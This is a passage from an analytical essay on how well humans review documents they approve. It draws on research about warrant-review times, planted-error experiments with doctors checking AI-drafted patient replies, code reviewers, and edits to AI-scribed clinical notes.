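Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge has no source to check a risk score against and cannot yet know the outcome, whereas the manager can look up a cited study today. People may well be better at overseeing claims with a source they can open, though they still need the time and inclination to open it. Green's objection is stronger for a forecast or recommendation in the same report.

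Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review. A similar rule under Article 50(4) would let publishers leave off the label only after showing that their reviewers catch errors. That would be a heavy burden for a small website, but reasonable for a company publishing thousands of AI-drafted articles a month. The Code instead lets both rely on a description of how their review is supposed to work.

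## Logs of how long signatories read

A signatory to the EU's Code can show an authority its review policy without keeping a record of any particular review. But document approval software often records when someone opened a file and when they clicked. These times are evidence of what the signer did, independent of the signer's account. Researchers have used such times to study judges, who have a duty to read before signing search warrants, and people buying software online, who have no such duty.

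### Software buyers and the license agreement

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small portion.

They were testing the "informed minority" hypothesis, an argument for leaving standard terms alone. Suppose one buyer in ten reads the license and won't buy if it contains a harsh term. A seller that uses the same license for everybody would lose a tenth of its sales by including such a term, so it may leave the term out, which also protects the nine who don't read it. The argument works best when sellers can't tell readers from non-readers, as Plaut and Bartlett (2011) note in *Blind Consent?*. But if only two shoppers in 1,000 open the license, a harsh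 term costs the seller at most 0.2 percent of its sales, which is probably less than the term is worth.

AI-drafted reports could have an informed minority too. A consultancy might check every citation if it feared that a few clients would look them up, as Chris Rudge did with Deloitte's report, and the clients who never look would also benefit. Nobody has measured how many clients look up citations, so a company can't assume that enough of them do to make a consultancy check its own.

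Requiring a click hardly changes how many people read. The American Law Institute recommended that online software sellers use clickwraps, partly in the hope that more people would read the license. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler tracked 47,399 households' visits to the websites of 81 software sellers for a month. She estimated that shoppers viewed clickwrap licenses only 0.36 percent more often than licenses behind a link, which appears to mean about four extra readers per 1,000 shoppers. Even this overstates how many people read the license, because she counted anyone who spent at least one second on the license page as a reader, and the average license ran to about 2,300 words. The sellers chose their own designs, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is hard to see what difference between sellers could hide a large effect.

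Opening the license didn't seem to affect what people bought either. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that shoppers who read a license were equally likely to buy the software however one-sided the terms were.

Plaut and Bartlett asked 182 American students why they skip such agreements. Common answers were that the agreements are too long, that they are all the same, and that there is no choice but to agree. In a second study, on a simulated music website, a shorter agreement led more people to understand the terms and more to reject them. Unlike those students, the manager can change the document. But the manager may also find it too long and, after approving a dozen similar ones, may think they are all the same.

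### Utah judges and search warrants

American police usually need a warrant to search a home. An officer submits an affidavit, or sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The resident almost never knows about the application, so nobody argues against it, and the judge is supposed to be the check on the police.

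de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analyzed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 Utah judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's electronic system records, to the second, when the officer submits the affidavit, when the judge first opens it, when the judge decides, and when the officer serves the warrant. They know of no other state that records when the judge opens the application. Without that time, an application that waited an hour in a queue would look like one that a judge studied for an hour. de Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the times through a public records request, which the state at first refused.

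The median review took three minutes, or 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals alone. Judges opened and approved one application in ten within a minute. They approved over 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The recorded times are upper limits on reading time because they also include any editing of the warrant, the clicks needed to issue it, and any interruptions.

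In a study published in 1985, researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings, and the median took 2 minutes 12 seconds. Electronic approval may therefore not be the cause of short reviews.

Judges spent much longer on the applications they refused, with a median of nearly seven minutes. In principle a refusal could be quicker, since a judge can stop at the first missing element but must find them all to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve an application when they open it, and finish quickly if everything looks normal. That is a sensible way to limit reading time if bad applications look bad, but it would work poorly on the manager's report, because an invented study looks just like a real one.

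### Whether the quick reviews had innocent explanations

Because short documents take less time to read, de Figueiredo and colleagues compared review times with document length. They could count words only for approved applications, since the state had not kept the text of the others. The median affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult a little over four minutes at the usual nonfiction reading speed of about 238 words a minute. Judges probably read legal documents faster, so the researchers tested speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. Even at 650, judges could not have read a substantial share of the affidavits in full in the time they spent. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the applications they approved.

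They also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few applications left open for hours can hide the pattern in the rest. When they controlled for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, judges spent about a minute longer for every extra 600 words, which is roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

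Judges, lawyers and academics who saw early results suggested other explanations. Drunk-driving warrants, which let police take a blood sample, are short and formulaic, and officers need them fast because the alcohol is leaving the suspect's body. Officers investigating a group may submit nearly identical affidavits for each suspect. A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the officer's corrections. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested each explanation by removing the applications it covered and recalculating the median.

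| Approved applications included | Number | Median review (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29,809 | 2:50 |
| Drunk-driving warrants only | 6,256 | 1:58 |
| All except drunk-driving warrants | 23,553 | 3:11 |
| Without affidavits nearly identical to another | 15,967 | 2:38 |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2:53 |

None of these made much difference. Removing the near-duplicates even lowered the median, apparently because longer affidavits were more likely to resemble others.

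Judges also pointed out that they don't need to read every word. An affidavit includes standard wording and what Utah's system calls a "hero statement", in which officers describe their training and experience. The researchers used a language model to pick out only the facts of each case, which cut the median length to 465 words. Many reviews were still too short for the judge to have read even the facts.

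But reading 465 words takes about two minutes at ordinary speed, so a judge who spent the median three minutes on a typical affidavit could have read the facts and had just under a minute left to weigh them and issue the warrant. That is compatible with a hurried but real review, though the approvals that took less than a minute are much harder to defend.

Two other explanations remain possible. A judge might see enough in the first few paragraphs and stop reading, though de Figueiredo and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results and warn that later facts can undermine earlier ones. Some judges also reported that the software logged them out in the middle of a review. If that restarted the clock, the recorded times would be too short. The researchers found no sign that it did, but say their data might not reveal it.

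### Warrants that judges should have caught

To see whether speed had led to bad approvals, de Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 approved warrants chosen at random. As they had expected, most seemed justified, but several had very little support. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people in the car, although the affidavit didn't explain what the DNA would prove. More often the faults were minor, such as a missing address or a confusing sentence.

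The researchers then looked at approvals that took a minute or less. There were 1,863, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, and their affidavits were about as long as the rest. They read 40 of these affidavits. Some were short or consisted mostly of the officer's qualifications, so a quick approval was reasonable. However, one judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime, no-knock search based on an affidavit with nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts. Reading all of it in that time would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute.

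Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the warrant repeated the mistake. It didn't identify the phone's owner, so as written it could have covered anyone's phone of that description. The error was probably harmless, but someone who read the warrant before signing it would have had a good chance of noticing.

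These examples show that bad warrants got through, but not how often. The researchers don't give an error rate for either sample, so it is unclear whether the one-minute approvals contained more mistakes than the slower ones. They acknowledge that they don't know how long a proper review should take or what share of the applications deserved approval. They also had no text for the refused applications, and their data come from a single state and end in January 2020.

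### Insurance claims rejected in batches

Unlike the Utah judges, who opened each application, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had been rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files, ProPublica reported in March 2023. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for in that condition, and passed the mismatches to a doctor, who signed the rejections. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

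That adds up to about 100 hours of work. The average may hide some claims that a doctor studied closely, but if a proper look takes two minutes, 100 hours is enough for only 3,000 of the 300,000 claims, or 1%.

Cigna disputed the report. It described the process as a way to pay doctors faster for routine, low-cost procedures and said the review took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. Patients sued in federal court in California that July, and in March 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

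Cigna's defense would be stronger if the company had presented the rejections as automated. A simple rule that compares two codes may well be accurate, and a doctor may add little to it. But the doctor's signature suggests that someone with medical training considered the patient's case. The manager's company can likewise either tell the client that software produced the 60 statements and nobody checked them, or have somebody check them.

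### Consumers, judges and managers

The manager is more like the judges than like the software buyers. Both the manager and a judge have a duty to review the document and can refuse or change it, and their bad decisions harm somebody else.

Duty and power do seem to matter. Hardly any shoppers opened the license, while the judges opened every application they decided and refused some of them. But the two studies measure different things, and the Utah results show that professionals with a duty to review a document don't always read all of it.

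Some of the pressures on judges also apply to the manager. Judges see only the officer's side, and a manager reading an AI draft likewise sees only the evidence the system included. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges also get little feedback, because they rarely learn whether a search found what the police were looking for. An older study of 7,500 criminal cases found that defendants got physical evidence thrown out in only 0.69 percent of them. If nobody notices the false statements in a document the manager approved, the manager gets no feedback either and may conclude that a quick read is enough.

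The judges' haste is easier to excuse for other reasons too. Utah's on-call judges may get a request late at night, along with arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions. The legal standard, probable cause, is also low. Judges in two surveys put it at about 45 to 50 percent certainty on average. The manager has to be surer than that, because few clients would accept a report whose factual statements were as likely to be false as true. A report is also seldom as urgent as a blood test.

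Checking the report also takes the manager more time per page than reviewing an affidavit takes a judge. The judge decides mainly from what the affidavit says, so most of the work is reading, but the manager has to look outside the report to find out whether a cited study exists.

### What reading time can rule out

A time log is most useful for ruling things out. Let W be the number of words in a document, r the fastest plausible reading speed, n the number of statements that someone must compare with a source, and s the shortest time that one comparison takes. Reading everything and checking every statement then takes at least

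W/r + n × s

The manager's report is 40 double-spaced pages, or about 10,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 650 words a minute. Checking the 60 statements would take another two hours if each took two minutes.

A manager who approved the report after four minutes can't have read it all. One who took 30 minutes could have read it but had time to check only about seven of the statements. One who took three hours could have read it and checked every statement, but may have been doing something else for part of that time. The longest review in the Utah data lasted about 126 days, which isn't a sign of unusual care.

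These limits apply only to work the log covers. The manager may have read a printed copy the day before, or an analyst may have checked the statements in another program. A company that wants to rely on such work needs a record of it that identifies the version of the report. Without that record, the client has to trust the manager's own account, even though the log shows four minutes of reading.

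An approval time that is short but still long enough for reading is ambiguous. In Utah, each additional year of experience as a judge was associated with about 13 seconds less per approval. Experienced judges may have learned where the problems usually are, or they may have stopped looking for them, and either could produce the same times. How often reviewers edit an AI draft is ambiguous in the same way.

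Reading slowly doesn't help when nothing in the document points to the error. In Louisville, Kentucky, a judge reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes, including the one for the home of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead during the search in March 2020. That is an average of 2.4 minutes per warrant, only slightly faster than the Utah median. Later investigations showed that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. A careful judge could have noticed other weaknesses in the affidavit, but could have reread the false statements without discovering that they were false, whereas the manager can open the cited studies to check the document's claims.

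Setting a minimum reading time would be a mistake. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a timer would make officers wait longer without necessarily making judges read more. A manager who has to keep the report open for 20 minutes can answer email in another window, and the log would then overstate the time spent reading.

Still, logs are better than asking people how long they read. Judges who heard the results were shocked that any review had taken less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. A company that surveys its managers about their review habits can expect similar overestimates.

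### What an approval rate can't settle

The 98 percent approval rate sounds damning, but it depends on the quality of the applications as well as the care of the judges. Officers have good reasons to submit sound affidavits, since a refusal costs them time and a court may later throw out the evidence. If judges never refuse a sound application, then

share refused = share defective × detection rate

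where the detection rate is the share of defective applications that judges catch. Utah judges refused about 7 percent of first submissions. Perhaps 7 percent were defective and the judges caught them all. Perhaps 28 percent were defective and they caught a quarter. Both give the same approval rate, but in the second case judges approved 21 bad applications out of every 100.

Comparing reviewers who do the same work gives better evidence. Some Utah judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 percent. Median review times also varied, by a factor of nine or ten in the most extreme case. If two such judges receive similar applications, they can't both be applying the same standard equally well. But the applications may have differed somewhat, because police officers told the researchers they sometimes held one back until a more favorable judge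 came on duty.

A company could easily make the same comparison among its managers if its software already records reading times. If one manager sends back a fifth of the AI-drafted reports and another sends back none, the company would have reason to look at both, since the first may be fussy and the second may not be reading. To find out, it would have to give them reports with errors it already knows about.

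## Experiments with errors planted in the document

A company that wants to know whether a manager would catch a false statement can put one in a report and wait. A mistake that someone inserts on purpose to test reviewers is called a planted error. It supplies the number missing from the Utah warrant data, where nobody knew how many applications were defective. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know how many there are, so they can calculate

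detection rate = planted errors found ÷ planted errors present

They still have to decide what counts as finding an error.

### A social network that asked for a first-born child

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. One clause in its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Another allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the U.S. National Security Agency.

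About three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. They all had to open the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds there. Half spent 14 seconds or less, enough to read about 60 words. 93 percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed the planted clauses.

"Missed" here means that a student didn't raise the clause as a concern. Jeff Sovern reports on a consumer law blog that nine students raised it. A student who saw the clause but took it for a joke would count as missing it, though few can have read that far in 14 seconds.

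The same researchers tested 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), this time with a clause demanding a kidney. Four people mentioned the clause, and 83 percent accepted the terms. Thirty-seven people kept the page open for at least five minutes, and at least 33 of them didn't mention the kidney. Participants averaged 81 seconds on NameDrop's terms, though they reported spending around 12 or 13 minutes on the terms when they signed up for real social networks.

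Like the software buyers, these people had no duty to read, so an experiment with professionals is a better guide to the manager.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems now use AI to draft the replies. In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues used a simulation to test how well doctors check these drafts. PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, reports that 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

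Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. Two drafts were inaccurate:

- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.

The other two left out something urgent:

- One failed to recognize signs of a possible blood clot.
- One answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses.

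The line between the two kinds is blurry, because a reply that treats ketoacidosis as a stomach bug is also wrong about the illness.

Each of the four faulty drafts contained an error that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent, or four doctors, must have edited the draft and left the error in. As with California's police reports, an edit doesn't prove that someone checked the substance.

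In a survey afterward, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75 percent that they were safe to use and 70 percent that they were accurate. At least 14 of the 15 doctors who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient an error. The ratings are more reasonable than this suggests, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and a doctor may have been judging the set as a whole.

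Biro and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts made the doctors less watchful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways people follow bad advice from an automated system. They may overlook signs of an error, or see the signs but trust the system over their own judgment. A doctor who sent the stomach-virus reply could have done either, and the edits alone can't show which.

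If the manager caught one-third of errors, as the doctors did, a report with six false statements would reach the client with about four of them. A report with three would reach the client free of errors about one time in 27, assuming the manager's chance of catching each error is independent of the others. Managers may catch errors at a different rate than doctors, but a reviewer who catches some errors can still approve a faulty document almost every time.

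### Approving a draft instead of writing one

A doctor who writes a reply from scratch first has to work out what might be wrong with the child, but a doctor who receives a draft can start by asking whether it sounds right. Advice about stomach viruses does sound right for a child who is vomiting. Biro and colleagues mention two biases that fit this: doctors may assume that the AI's answer matches their own, or stop considering other diagnoses once they see a plausible one.

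Drafts seem to influence what doctors write. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, with and without drafts from GPT-4. Their replies were more consistent with one another when they had drafts. That could be an improvement if the drafts reminded them of good advice, but several doctors could also repeat the same mistake. The AI's replies contained more patient education and fewer direct instructions to act.

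Drafts can also leave out questions a doctor would have asked. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-generated replies with what doctors had written in 146,000 conversations with patients and found that the AI often skipped follow-up questions (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). The doctor reviewing a draft then has to notice a missing question, such as how long a sick child has been ill. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. A doctor who approves drafts quickly may save time partly by skipping the thinking that writing requires.

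However, all 20 doctors in the simulation worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with an AI system's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, so the AI helped them overall even though they sometimes adopted its mistakes.

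The errors in that experiment were the AI's own, but the researchers knew the right answers and could tell when a physician accepted a wrong one. Physicians resisted incorrect advice 92 percent of the time when it had no citation, but only 35 percent of the time when it had one. Citations also raised the rate at which they adopted correct recommendations from 34 to 77 percent.

The participants themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, so those the AI had already persuaded may have rated its sources generously. The result is still a warning for the manager, who could open a cited study, find a passage that seems to support a false claim, and become more confident in that claim.

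### Whether knowing that AI wrote it helps

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, and 61 percent said they require more evidence to approve AI-written code than human-written code. About 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change if they were still unsure about it, while 19 percent would block a human-written one.

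In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants each reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI system. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

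The researchers also counted how often people rejected correct revisions. The detection rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects every revision catches every error without distinguishing correct revisions from wrong ones.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 engineers at Microsoft reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs each. The researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author had used AI and whether that author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Disclosing AI use didn't change the reviewers' ratings, but they rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when a senior engineer had supposedly written it.

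Butler and colleagues studied these ratings and don't give a detection rate. But some engineers left no comments even on the code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers required at least one comment. The engineers were fairly experienced and on average rated their confidence in reviewing code at 3.6 out of 5. Nearly all used AI to write code, which may be why the label meant little to them.

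Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. Humans had written all the code, but some passages were labeled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at complex passages for up to 60 percent longer when those passages had the label. Their eyes made jumps of about the same length between resting points, though these jumps usually get shorter when people inspect text more closely. The researchers didn't score how many faults the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

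A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In a laboratory study of 28 people described by Rahman and colleagues, those who knew that code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. Labeling the AI-generated parts of a report may therefore help some reviewers, but a company shouldn't count on it.

### Errors of omission

A manager who checks all 60 statements in the report will eventually reach the false ones, but not information the report leaves out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no passage to inspect, and that a summary can be accurate while lacking a condition that changes its meaning. The statement "the program cut readmissions by 12 percent" could repeat its source's figure correctly but omit that the drop occurred only among patients under 50.

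Finding omissions also takes more comparisons. A reviewer can find false statements by comparing each statement in the document with the source, but finding omissions means going through every fact in the source, deciding which ones matter, and looking for those in the document. A summary is shorter than its source, so the source usually contains many more facts than the summary has statements. For the manager's report, the source is all the relevant research, including studies the AI system never cited. The lawyer's petition in Florida similarly left out the law that decided the case.

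Omissions also seem to be common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions automatically, counts 46 omissions and five hallucinations among the problems the physicians reported. One hallucination changed the severity of a patient's heart valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe".

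Physicians can report only the errors they notice, so if omissions are harder to notice, the true imbalance is larger than 46 to five. But this imbalance varies between tasks. OmitEHR also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, in which 47 percent contained omissions and 42 percent contained hallucinations.

There is little evidence that people catch fewer omissions than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors in the patient-message simulation caught both at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third. The simulation had only two errors of each kind, so the result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The omissions may also have been unusually easy to find, because the patient's message was short and described the symptoms that the draft had ignored. A reviewer checking a draft against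 a 300-page medical record would have to search much harder.

### Reviewers who found most of the errors

Some reviewers did much better than the 20 doctors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment with 200 radiology reports containing planted errors such as missing words, insertions, misspellings and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists found 89 percent of the errors, less senior ones 80 percent, and GPT-4 83 percent.

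"LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence" reports two more studies of people looking for omissions. In one, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. In the other, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that could be detected from the rest of the report, and each found between 42 and 92 percent of them.

| Reviewers | Task | Share of errors found | Source |
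|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | Edit and send AI-drafted replies | About 33% | PcMED Project |
| Clinicians | Find omissions with the source document alongside | 50% | LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words in reports | 62% on average | LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence |
| Less senior radiologists | Find planted errors in reports | 80% | Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow |
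| Senior radiologists | Find planted errors in reports | 89% | Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow |

The radiologists with the best results were looking for errors, while the primary care doctors were trying to answer patients. Many of the radiology errors were also visible in the report itself, such as a "left" that should have been "right". No experiment in the table changed only the instructions or only the errors, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

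Knowing the subject probably helps too. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, an AI model found between 83 and 94 percent of errors. It matched the radiologists and did better than doctors from other specialties and people who weren't doctors. A manager who doesn't know the report's subject is more like the non-radiologists.

The fastest human reader in the experiment with 200 reports took about 25 seconds per report. An expert looking for mistakes in a short text can therefore review it quickly, and some Utah judges may have done so with the briefest affidavits.

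### How far these results apply to real approvals

Twenty doctors are too few for a precise estimate. Five of them (25 percent) caught the ketoacidosis, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 49 percent. Recruiting more doctors would narrow the interval, but four errors still couldn't represent all the mistakes an AI system might make. Newer systems may also make different mistakes from the ones researchers planted in 2025.

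The stakes were also artificial. No child would get sicker if a doctor sent the wrong reply, so some doctors may have taken less care than they would at work. Others may have taken more because researchers would look at their edits.

Four of the simulation's 18 drafts (22 percent) contained errors, which is probably a higher share than doctors see in practice. In the oncology study that Hu and colleagues describe, about 7 percent of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, though that figure leaves out milder errors. If long runs of sound drafts make doctors less watchful, as Biro and colleagues suspect, doctors would catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the simulation. With better AI systems, far fewer errors would reach reviewers, but reviewers could catch an even smaller share of them because they would have less practice at finding them.

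Participants may also suspect a test. A request for a kidney on a website will make anyone who reads it suspicious, and a doctor who finds one planted error may start looking for others. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch reduced the risk by telling the older participants that they were evaluating a site before its launch. Khojah and colleagues told their participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have made them more relaxed than they would be at work. Suspicion tends to raise detection rates, so it can't easily explain why the doctors' rate was so low.

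The manager's company could avoid some of these problems by planting errors in its own reports. It would need quite a few. If a manager's true detection rate is d, the margin of error for an estimate from n planted errors is roughly

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

If a manager catches a third of the errors, an estimate of that rate has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points with 20 planted errors and about 9 with 100. At one error per report, a manager who approves two reports a week would need nearly a year to reach 100. Pooling several managers' results would be faster but would show only their average. Before each report went to the client, the company would also have to reliably remove every planted error the manager missed.

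## Workplace records of AI drafts and AI-written code

Tests with planted errors show what reviewers miss under test conditions. To see what reviewers do at work, researchers can compare an AI draft with the version somebody later signed, since hospitals and software companies often keep both. The comparison shows what people changed, but usually not how many errors they could have found.

### Edits to AI-drafted visit notes

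An AI scribe listens to a doctor's appointment with a patient and drafts the note for the patient's medical record. The doctor then edits the note and approves it as a whole. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors who volunteered used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024.

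The scribe's vendor counted the words each doctor added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the finished note. Because of technical problems, it could supply figures for only 960 individual notes. The doctor changed 9.0 percent of the words in the median note and nothing in 14.9 percent of the notes. Doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

The doctors also assessed 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18 percent, invented information in 11.5 percent, and real remarks that the AI had garbled or credited to the wrong person in 9.3 percent. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problems, but 5.3 percent had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. In one draft, the AI wrongly wrote that the patient had diabetes. In another, it wrote that a patient with ankle pain should start taking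 aspirin, which was not part of the treatment plan.

If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the 7,545 initially contained a potentially serious error. The true number may be higher, since the doctors could report only the errors they noticed. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

### Why an edit rate is ambiguous

As with California's police reports, edits don't show how carefully a doctor reviewed a draft. A short calculation with the Davis figures illustrates this.

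Let a be the share of drafts that contain an error, d the share of those faulty drafts that the doctor corrects, and s the share of drafts that the doctor edits for other reasons, such as style. If these are independent of one another, the share of drafts left untouched is

(1 − s) × (1 − a × d)

At Davis, doctors left 14.9 percent of drafts untouched. Judging by the drafts they assessed, about 32 percent were faulty (a). The formula puts s, the share of drafts they would edit for reasons other than a fault, at 78 percent if they corrected every faulty draft and 85 percent if they corrected none. Nobody measured s, and both figures are plausible, so the untouched share is consistent with either case.

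The ear, nose and throat doctors in the pilot found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family doctors did. Most of their edits were presumably a matter of taste, though there were only three of these doctors.

The size of an edit doesn't show how much it matters either. In the Dartmouth study of patient messages, the AI drafted a reply to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea, suggesting that her acid reflux drug might require changes to her diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. That edit changed the likely diagnosis, but a word count would give it less weight than a rewritten greeting and sign-off.

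Changes over time are more informative. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how many notes doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, as an early sign that their vigilance has changed. If the share of notes one doctor left unedited jumped from 15 to 60 percent in a month, someone should read a sample of that doctor's notes. But the jump could also mean that the drafts had improved. The Dartmouth researchers adapted AI models to the way individual doctors write, which reduced editing by 26 percent. They wanted to save doctors time, so they considered this a success. An auditor who didn't know the model had changed could mistake the drop in editing for carelessness.

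### Drafted replies to patients

A doctor can also discard a draft and start again. At a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, clinicians answering patients' messages could open either an AI draft or a blank reply. The software did not let them send a draft straight to the patient. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 919 messages that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024.

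Clinicians started with the AI draft for 58 percent of the messages, but only 43 percent of those replies kept more than about a tenth of its text. In these 227 replies, a quarter of the total, the median word overlap with the draft was 86 percent.

These clinicians were clearly selective about which AI drafts they used. They may still have missed errors in the drafts they kept, because rejecting an unhelpful draft is easier than finding a mistake in a helpful one. They could also easily reject a draft and start from a blank page, whereas a manager who rejects a 40-page report may have nothing to send the client.

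Using the drafts didn't save a significant amount of time. The median reply took 153 seconds when the clinician kept a meaningful part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. Those who kept the draft spent 19 seconds longer before starting to reply, then 14 seconds less writing. At the usual nonfiction reading speed, 19 seconds is enough to read about 75 words, and the median draft had 53, so the clinicians had time to read the whole draft, though the log can't show that they did.

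*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern at the University of California, San Diego. The study compared 52 doctors who received drafts with 70 who did not. Some of the 52 got access three weeks later than the others. Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8 percent and made replies 17.9 percent longer, but did not significantly change the time doctors spent writing them.

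By default, the San Diego software also added to these replies a notice that part of the message was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce one AI draft that had this notice at the bottom before any doctor had edited it.

In that case the sentence was true. The AI had suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy, but the doctor kept only the opening line and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. A doctor who sent a draft unread would have given the patient the same assurance unless they deleted it. The manager's company would make the same mistake if its software printed "reviewed by" on every report before the manager opened it.

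### What the doctor's signature added

A better way to judge a sign-off is to count the errors just before and just after it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues did this for an older technology in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018). They studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organizations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

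The researchers listened to the recordings repeatedly to make their own accurate transcripts, then counted the errors in each version of the note. They classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
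|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor's signature | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

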